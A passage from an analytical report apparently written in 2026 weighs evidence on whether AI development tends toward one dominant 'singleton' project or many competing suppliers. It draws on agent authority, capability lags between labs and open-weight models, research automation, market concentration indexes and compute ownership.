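For that, it would help to know how many of a user's accounts an agent can reach, how much it can spend or change without approval, and how often it takes on work that nobody assigned. OpenAI's description gives only a rough idea of these. Forlini reports that a dot can send emails and make purchases if the user has given it access. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices on its own initiative that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's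 policy, but waits for the user's approval before it starts a refund request.

More people could soon have agents of this kind for reasons, such as lower prices, that fit any of the futures. At first OpenAI sold dots to individuals only with plans costing at least $100 a month. In December it added them to the $20 plan, after improvements in efficiency. Elon Musk has called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" relative to revenue. If prices fall, companies will offer longer and more frequent runs even if the agents get no better at working alone. Otherwise, an agent may stop because its owner has run out of budget, which doesn't show that it couldn't have continued.

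Distrust could also limit how much authority people give AI agents. A personal agent needs access to email, contacts and calendars. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, warns that it could read or record messages from people who don't know the recipient uses an agent. According to 方, OpenAI advises users to build trust gradually, for example by connecting a calendar first.

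A million agents from one supplier, each working for a different user, would have conflicting instructions, so they would not amount to a singleton even if their combined authority were wide. But the supplier could change the models behind all of them. An analyst should therefore record who can alter an agent as well as who gives it orders. Otherwise, the analyst could miss a great deal of authority gathering in one company, because each agent would look like a modest personal service.

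### How much breadth and persistence can tell us

The following example uses invented probabilities and an observer who starts out thinking a singleton and AI services are equally likely. "Wide authority" means that most large companies let agents run continuing operations across several departments without approving each action.

| Observation | Probability if a singleton is coming | Probability if AI services are coming | Updated estimate for a singleton |
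|---|---|---|---|
| The leading models are broad | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Agents hold wide authority | 0.50 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Companies say that agents hold wide authority | 0.70 | 0.49 | 59% |

Breadth changes the estimate by one percentage point. Wide authority has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, but only if the observer can verify it. If companies always report wide authority when it exists and also claim it 40% of the time when it doesn't, as the last row assumes, the ratio falls to 1.4.

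Wide authority is also stronger evidence against bounded services than for a singleton. Suppose rival general AIs were a third possibility, all three were equally likely at the start, and wide authority were as probable under rival general AIs as under a singleton. Verified evidence of wide authority would then leave services at 13% and the other two at 43% each. A singleton and rival general AIs differ in who controls the agents, so evidence about breadth or persistence cannot separate them.

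Better records would help with verification. 方 reports that, according to OpenAI's managers, users can see what information their dots have accessed, so the company must already keep some of the necessary logs. Figures for all users combined, such as the share of purchases and messages that went ahead without approval, would be much more informative than another benchmark average. Suppliers could publish them without revealing what any one person's agent did.

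## How far ahead is the leader, and is AI research speeding itself up?

Broad, persistent agents would fit a singleton and a world of rival general AIs equally well. The size of the leader's lead could tell the two apart, because rivals would fall behind only in the first.

Test scores alone are a poor measure of a lead. A ten-point gain may take a month on one part of a scale and a year on another, and revising the test can change every score. Analysts therefore often measure the gap in time, by counting the days since a leading model first reached the follower's current score.

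*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this calculation with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis designed the index to compare models released years apart, using the same kind of fitted curves as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

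Neither model changed in those 29 days. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. If a follower released a new model every 100 days, and each matched a level the leader had reached 64 days before, the lag would swing between 64 and 164 days and average 114. Measuring the lag on a follower's launch day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

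The size of the gap also depends on which date counts as the launch. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026), Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. The gap between the two companies was therefore 52 days, and the gap between closed and open-weight models was 64 days.

### The leading labs are close together

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a second scale, the Intelligence Index, on 17 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed with about 62 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Google's best model scored 50 and the leader scored 58.

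Which model ranks first depends heavily on the choice of tests. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on one index. By late October, Willison found the two level at 53 on a later version of that index.

People who compare models' answers also see little difference. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, reports chess-style ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On a standard chess scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which raises that figure to 61%. Many everyday questions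 are too easy to reveal which model is better, so the difference may be larger on hard work.

Leads have also been short. GPT-4 was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023. Of all the models since then, OpenAI's o1 stayed in first place longest, for just over three months, according to Epoch AI. (A lab can lead for longer than any of its models if it replaces one leading model with another.)

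We would expect this if several rival general AIs were developing side by side. It is only weak evidence against a singleton, because a project could look just as ordinary a year before gaining a decisive lead.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models behind the best models shows how long only a few companies hold a published capability. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index.

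This is slightly longer than the three months that Epoch AI reported in October 2025. However, the earlier figure was an average over almost three years and the new one covers only five months, so the difference could reflect a few slow releases. The method also favors the follower, because it counts a model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

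Raschka's figures don't show that the gap has kept growing. The major open-weight releases he lists were mostly two to six months behind at launch: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days is shorter than Epoch AI's average, even though Raschka uses the stricter rule for catching up. But the two indexes contain different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has narrowed.

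A model's measured lag behind the leader can depend on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares it with closed models on the Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it.

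| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, computer security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, long security exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. It was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index and about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. A lag quoted without naming the test could therefore be almost any figure in this range.

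The trend in computer security is also unclear. The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured was narrower than the six to ten months it had found for earlier open-weight models. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

The gap between the United States and China mostly reflects the same evidence as the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, because the best open-weight models are usually Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi's 93 days would now be the latest figure for both gaps, so an analyst who recorded them as separate signals would be counting one model twice. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same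 date.

At today's pace, other organisations can download something close to a leading model within three to eight months, which favours a world of many suppliers. But this delay is weak evidence of the gap between the first and second labs, which matters more for whether a singleton emerges. Meta could widen the open-weight gap by keeping its next model closed, even if the leading lab's advantage over the second stayed the same.

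### Why the true gap may be larger

Public tests tend to understate how far followers are behind the leader. Developers can train towards a test whose questions they know, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 was about six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, it was 36 points behind (42% against 78%).

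The Intelligence Index changed in the same direction in October, when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests and moved 60% of the index to private questions or answers. In the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second with 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, in the new version, Kimi scored 46 and was 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis also made the tests harder, which spreads out models' scores even if nobody has trained towards the old questions, so we can't attribute all of the wider gap to secrecy.

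A second reason is that outsiders can only date a model from its release. The true gap between two labs is

true gap = public gap + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If the leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower used its own for one month, a public gap of 64 days would correspond to a true gap of about 125 days. If both waited equally long, the public gap would equal the true one, so the existence of internal models doesn't by itself show that the true gap is larger.

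Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as capable. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. An index of public models therefore missed about two months of Anthropic's lead. In a June update after the launch, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 first with 60 points but noted that it was unavailable, so the best model the public could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56.

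CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview alongside public models, giving a rare view of how a restricted model compares with them. Mythos Preview had a large lead in one skill, but the publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good or better in others. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in a browser component into an attack, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available goals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66% on a set of hard hacking puzzles, and the two were nearly level on PortBench.

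Epoch AI notes that the leading labs also sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased and give it no score on the capabilities index. Even excellent results in mathematics from such a system would not show how far ahead its owner is overall, since competitors may have strong internal models too.

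### Copying the leader

Followers stay within a few months of the leaders despite having much less computing power, partly by copying. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Labs that are behind can copy the leader's ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), several other labs produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in seven months. Knowing that something works saves much of the searching. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which each breakthrough opens a gap between the leader and its followers, which imitation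 then closes.

Labs that are behind can also copy a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Researchers have transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute. If it reduced the compute needed by a factor of four, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to a factor of 2.5.

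Distillation does a lot to close gaps, but it has limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. A version distilled into a smaller model scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than elsewhere, in which case public test scores would understate the gap. A model also still needs a lot of trial-and-error practice of its own to reason well in unfamiliar settings.

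Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader carried on. The largest labs can also take ideas from others by reading open research and hiring away its authors. Epoch AI concludes that copying probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

The leader can weaken distillation by withholding its best model, because rivals then can't train on its answers. Withholding the model also conceals the lead and keeps rivals from using the model in their own research. How long labs keep their best models internal is therefore one of the more useful things to track, although a lab may also hold a model back for safety testing or because a law requires it to wait.

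### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. This is the most widely quoted measure of research automation and also the least useful, because the share of code reveals neither how much time coding used to take nor how much of that time AI saves. If coding takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and AI makes coding s times faster, then

speed-up of the project = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

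If coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Most of the labs' compute spending goes on experiments, and faster coding doesn't increase the number of chips available to run them.

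AI's share of code can also rise without saving researchers any time. If researchers write the same 100 lines as before and AI adds 900 lines of charts and tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90%. The formula can also underestimate the benefit. Code that takes less effort to write might let researchers try ideas they would once have dismissed as too much work, or find experiments that use less compute.

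A better method is to measure the speed-up directly, by randomly allowing AI on some tasks and not on others. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than those in the trial, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust a lab's survey of its own staff.

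Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a judgement rather than a measurement. In April its researcher Anson Ho wrote that the advantage frontier labs get from running more of the best AI on their own research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and he expected this to change within a few years. Models have improved a lot since April, but in Hong's tests even the newest still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff. Some benchmarks, including Kan and colleagues' GDPx, now have tasks that involve improving AI. These tasks test whether a model can do a piece of research, not how much sooner it lets a lab finish.

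The third measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Its advantage is that it measures the results of research. If AI were making research much faster, the compute needed should start to fall faster.

Prices give a rough measure of recent progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Artificial Analysis first tested Astra.

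But cost and efficiency can change separately. Astra used only a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to get slightly better results on coding tasks, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so the cost per task stayed about the same. Tracking only cost would have missed the improvement, though token counts alone might have overstated it, since each token may have required more computation.

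These figures also concern running models, whereas a feedback loop in research depends more on how efficiently labs can train them. More importantly, the 13-fold yearly fall would have to become steeper to suggest that research was speeding up. Even then, labs have been adding staff and chips as well as AI, so outsiders would need to separate these causes before crediting AI with the change.

### When a speed-up widens the lead

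Faster research doesn't necessarily help the leader. In the following example, the leader is nine points ahead and every lab gains three points a month, so the lag is three months. Research then becomes twice as fast, in one of three ways. The table gives the gap a year later.

| Who speeds up | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| All labs, on the same day | 9 | 1.5 |
| Each lab, when it reaches the leader's starting score | 18 | 3 |
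| Only the leader | 45 | 7.5 |

The first case is likely if the speed-up comes from a model that every lab can buy. Every lab then covers nine points in half the time, so the follower's lag in months shrinks. In the second case, each lab has to build its own research AI, so the follower's speed-up comes three months after the leader's. This is the two-project race described earlier, where the gap in ability grows even though the gap in time stays the same.

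Only the third case widens the lead in months. The leader must have research AI that rivals can't buy, copy or build soon afterwards, enough compute to test the extra ideas it produces, and a way to keep its discoveries inside the lab. A compute advantage can make this more likely, because a lab with ten times as many chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers and still have chips left for their experiments. Epoch AI points out that the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

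Labs are now somewhere between the first case and the second. The leading companies all sell strong models that a competitor's staff could in principle use, and several companies can build their own. If the best research AI stayed internal for six months or a year instead of two months, the situation would be closer to the third case.

A widening gap is weak evidence for a singleton future, because it could also result from Chinese labs losing access to chips or a popular index switching to harder tests. Rising research automation is even weaker evidence, since it is expected in nearly every future with advanced AI. The two together are more informative if the leader pulls further ahead of its closest rival on private tests for at least two years, while controlled measurements show that the leader's research is speeding up more than the rival's.

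For example, using invented probabilities, suppose an observer gives a singleton a 20% chance. If a widening gap has a probability of 0.4 when a singleton is coming and 0.2 otherwise, seeing one raises the estimate to 33%. Rising automation is likely either way (0.95 against 0.85), so seeing it raises the estimate only to 22%. The full combination might have a probability of 0.3 if a singleton is coming and 0.03 otherwise, so seeing it would raise the estimate to 71%.

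No public data today comes close to showing that combination. The ranking of the top labs keeps changing, open-weight models have stayed a few months behind on most tests, and nobody outside the labs can measure how much AI speeds up their research. The labs' own statements are a poor substitute for measurement, because a company may want both to impress investors with its automation and to reassure regulators about it. Another estimate of the share of code written by AI would help less than knowing when each major model finished training, when researchers began using it, and when customers could.

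## Who holds the customers and the computing power?

Outsiders know little about how fast a lab's research is going, but they know more about its sales and chips, because companies have to give investors some of these figures. Both are evidence about which future is coming. If Drexler and Hanson are both right, customers should be spread across many suppliers. A project on its way to a decisive strategic advantage should gather compute, because its AI researchers would need chips to run on and more for their experiments.

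Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), or concentration index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the market shares of all n firms, in percent. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms has an index of 100. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated.

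### Three firms with most of the business

The most widely quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). Menlo, a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic earned 40% of what companies spent on access to language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three contribute

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

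The remaining 12% adds 144 if one firm has all of it, and almost nothing if many small firms share it. The index was between 2,770 and 2,914, about the same as for three and a half equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Officials use this threshold to help decide which mergers to examine, and firms in a market above it may still be competing.

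Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. For its estimate, Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 about what share of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published accounts, so it largely inferred spending from usage. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), agrees with the order of the three companies but treats the shares with caution.

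Anthropic's accounts provide a partial check on the 40% share. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. Menlo put all spending on model access that year at $12.5 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's worldwide revenue had come from model access, its share for the year could not have exceeded 37%. The figures may still be compatible, because Anthropic was growing so fast that its share in November was probably well above its average for the year. Estimates of its share are therefore of little use unless they are dated.

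Other publications have repeated Menlo's numbers, which can make the numbers look better supported than they are. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites Menlo as saying that the three companies controlled almost 90% of a $37 billion market. The $37 billion is Menlo's total for generative AI, including applications and infrastructure, while the 88% applies only to model access. An analyst who treated the two publications as independent would count one survey twice and overestimate the size of the model-access market threefold.

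### The answer depends on what we count

Prices per token differ enormously between language models. Suppose that on one platform for developers, a closed model handles 30% of the tokens at $5 per million, and seven open-weight models from different companies handle 10% each at 50 cents (these prices are invented). The index is 1,600 when calculated from tokens, which is below the threshold for high concentration, but about 6,600 when calculated from spending, because the closed model receives 81% of the money. Spending is the better guide to which supplier can afford more chips, though token shares better reflect how many suppliers developers use.

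Use of open-weight models also varies by type of customer. Menlo found that their share of use in large companies fell from 19% to 11% during 2025, with Chinese models at only 1%. Chinese models were spreading quickly among startups and independent developers. Menlo inferred this partly from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and another of Menlo's investments. Some of the income from open-weight models is hard to trace to their developers, because customers can run the models themselves or pay another company to run them.

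The index also differs in narrower markets. For models that write code, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%, so the index was at least 3,357. But programmers mostly use these models through coding tools. Brookings cites an estimate that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and the independent product Cursor had roughly equal shares of that market, totaling more than 70%, which gives an index of about 1,600 before counting smaller products. Cursor was built largely on Anthropic's models, so a programmer who chose it over Claude Code might still be using Anthropic's technology. Drexler's 2023 revision created this difficulty, because it has many services running on a few general models.

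Revenue is easier to verify, though the figures are incomplete. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, with Anthropic close behind OpenAI. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If these eight firms were the whole market and the two American labs had equal revenue, the index would be about 4,150. That leaves out Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from that of its advertising and cloud businesses. If Google earned half as much from AI as either lab, the index would fall to about 3,100.

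The labs have also counted their sales differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic reports everything the customer pays as its own revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI reported only its 20% share of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been $22 billion under OpenAI's rules, instead of $30 billion. If two labs each reported $30 billion and one made the same adjustment, their shares of the combined total would change from 50% each to 42% and 58%.

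| What we count | Who leads | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on models, end of 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Models for writing code, end of 2025 | Anthropic, 54% | At least 3,357 |
| Coding tools, early 2026 | Three products, roughly level | About 1,600 or more |
| AI revenue, August 2026 | OpenAI, narrowly | About 3,100 to 4,150, depending on Google |
| Users, 2026 | Probably OpenAI, with about a billion | No reliable total |

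All of these markets except coding tools are clearly highly concentrated. The table alone doesn't show whether the industry is moving towards one dominant firm.

### The leader keeps changing

The index does not depend on which firm has which share. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of the business market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, so the three contributed 2,693 to the index. Two years later they contributed 2,770, although OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic's had more than tripled.

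The estimate for mid-2025 was much lower. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%, and the squares of these shares add up to only 2,049. It is hard to know how much of the later rise was real, since a change in respondents can also move survey results by several points.

More recent accounts suggest that the order could change again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. Forlini calculates that the company's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by 47% between the second and third, which is still very fast. Forlini also cites a report that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts. Anthropic responded with cuts and discounts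 of its own.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, studied the supply of models instead of sales. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also identified the best model available at each price, forming a curve it calls the "AI Economic Frontier". The number of developers with a model on this curve rose from two to eight in three years, and they typically stayed on it for only a few months.

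This is good evidence that a leading model can quickly lose its advantage, but weaker evidence about customers, because a developer can offer the best cheap model and still sell very little. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few large firms dominate it, but acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get. It also expects the risks to competition to grow. Companies with many users can collect more data to improve their models, and companies that own data centres can favour their own products.

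Customers' ability to switch limits what a leading lab can do with a large market share. Brookings reports that Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy, in 2025, then OpenAI itself later that year, and xAI in January 2026. Google and OpenAI also forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Cutting off a competitor does limited harm while other labs sell models that are about as good and open-weight models are only a few months behind. It would be more serious if the best lab stopped selling to whole industries and customers could find no close substitute. If that lasted a long time, it would resemble Hanson's UberTool, whereas cutting off a direct competitor is ordinary commercial behaviour.

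### Owning and renting chips

Sales show which products people want today. Computing power is more directly relevant to whether one project could pull ahead. But a company can own or rent chips, and it can use them for purposes unrelated to frontier AI.

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by how many simple calculations each chip can perform per second, relative to an H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion uses the manufacturers' specifications, so real performance can differ depending on the task.

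Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In another version of the estimate, their share rose from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both versions show a rise, but the difference between them is more than half as large as the rise itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

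The five have a combined share of 71%, but with Google at 25%, Meta at about 10% and the other three at 12% each, they would contribute only roughly 1,150 to the index, less than half the figure for sales of models to companies. Concentration is much greater further up the supply chain. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone gives an index of 8,100. However, Nvidia sells to all the main competitors, so its position doesn't by itself put any AI project ahead.

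The leading independent labs own very few chips. OpenAI mostly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. An index of chip ownership would therefore nearly omit two of the most important AI companies and count chips that Anthropic uses as Google's.

Some labs even rent compute from direct competitors. SpaceX bought xAI and with it the Colossus data centres in Memphis. Epoch AI reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent a similar amount from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. A company that thought it was about to win a decisive race would be reluctant to rent its rivals this much compute.

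Renting also gives the owner of the chips some power over the lab. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three resell Anthropic's models, and Google competes with it by building frontier models of its own. Long contracts protect both sides for now, but a lab that tried to use its AI against everyone else would be running that AI in other companies' data centers. Labs may become less dependent on these companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

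Google, by contrast, owns more compute than its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind had 46% of Google's working chips at the end of 2025. The rest served cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Google could more than double the lab's compute by moving all its chips to DeepMind, without buying any more. This would require breaking contracts and giving up a great deal of income, so it would be a much stronger signal than another large order for chips.

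### Who uses the compute?

Epoch AI's newest data cover five American labs. The table combines figures from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with Epoch AI's estimates for a year earlier. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column assumes 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide, depending on how long buyers took to install new chips.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth | Share of world, 2025 |
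|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× | 4–5% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too small to be certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's compute, and that all five labs together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

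The index depends heavily on the denominator. The five labs' holdings contribute only about 325 when counted as shares of all working AI chips, assuming there are 16 million. Counted as shares of the labs' combined compute, they give about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal labs. The 2,200 figure had barely changed from a year earlier, but the five labs' combined compute had grown about fourfold while the world's stock roughly tripled, so frontier labs as a group held a growing share of the total.

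The estimate for OpenAI is the best of these, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI divided this power among Nvidia's chip models according to Nvidia's sales, then used the power each model needs to calculate the number of chips. For 2025, this gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.64 million from a separate calculation based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services.

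Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to make that number look small. By this measure Anthropic had 74% as much capacity as OpenAI, but in 2025 it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the parent company's compute goes to the frontier lab, and it calls its DeepMind figure for 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

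Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Both labs' spending is growing faster than that, and a dollar buys more computing power each year, so both are very likely increasing their share of the total.

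Anthropic is paying for computing power largely out of sales. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. Customers' money can buy chips, which can produce better models and attract more customers. This is the cumulative advantage that Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought could widen a lead. It can also work in reverse, because Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchase and lease payments, while its customers have made no comparable commitment to stay. Large commitments are therefore a poor measure of a lab's strength, which should be judged only by the chips it has working.

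### One project's share, year after year

Epoch AI gives a simple example of how quickly frontier labs could absorb the world's compute. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of it, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

which reaches about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Chip production would then limit their growth, because they could no longer expand by taking compute from other users. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production might not be able to keep up.

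But the two labs' combined share is a poor indicator of a singleton. If each ended up with 40%, the index would be at least 3,200 and each would have a rival of equal size. If one had 75% and the other 5%, their combined share would still be 80%, but the index would be at least 5,650. Analysts should therefore track each lab separately.

Waiting until one project has most of the world's chips would be a mistake, because the leader's share might look unremarkable even if progress were very rapid. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario where one company pulls ahead by automating its research, projected that the largest two or three developers would have 15 to 20% each. OpenAI may already have reached the bottom of that range. The change in share from year to year would be more informative than the share itself.

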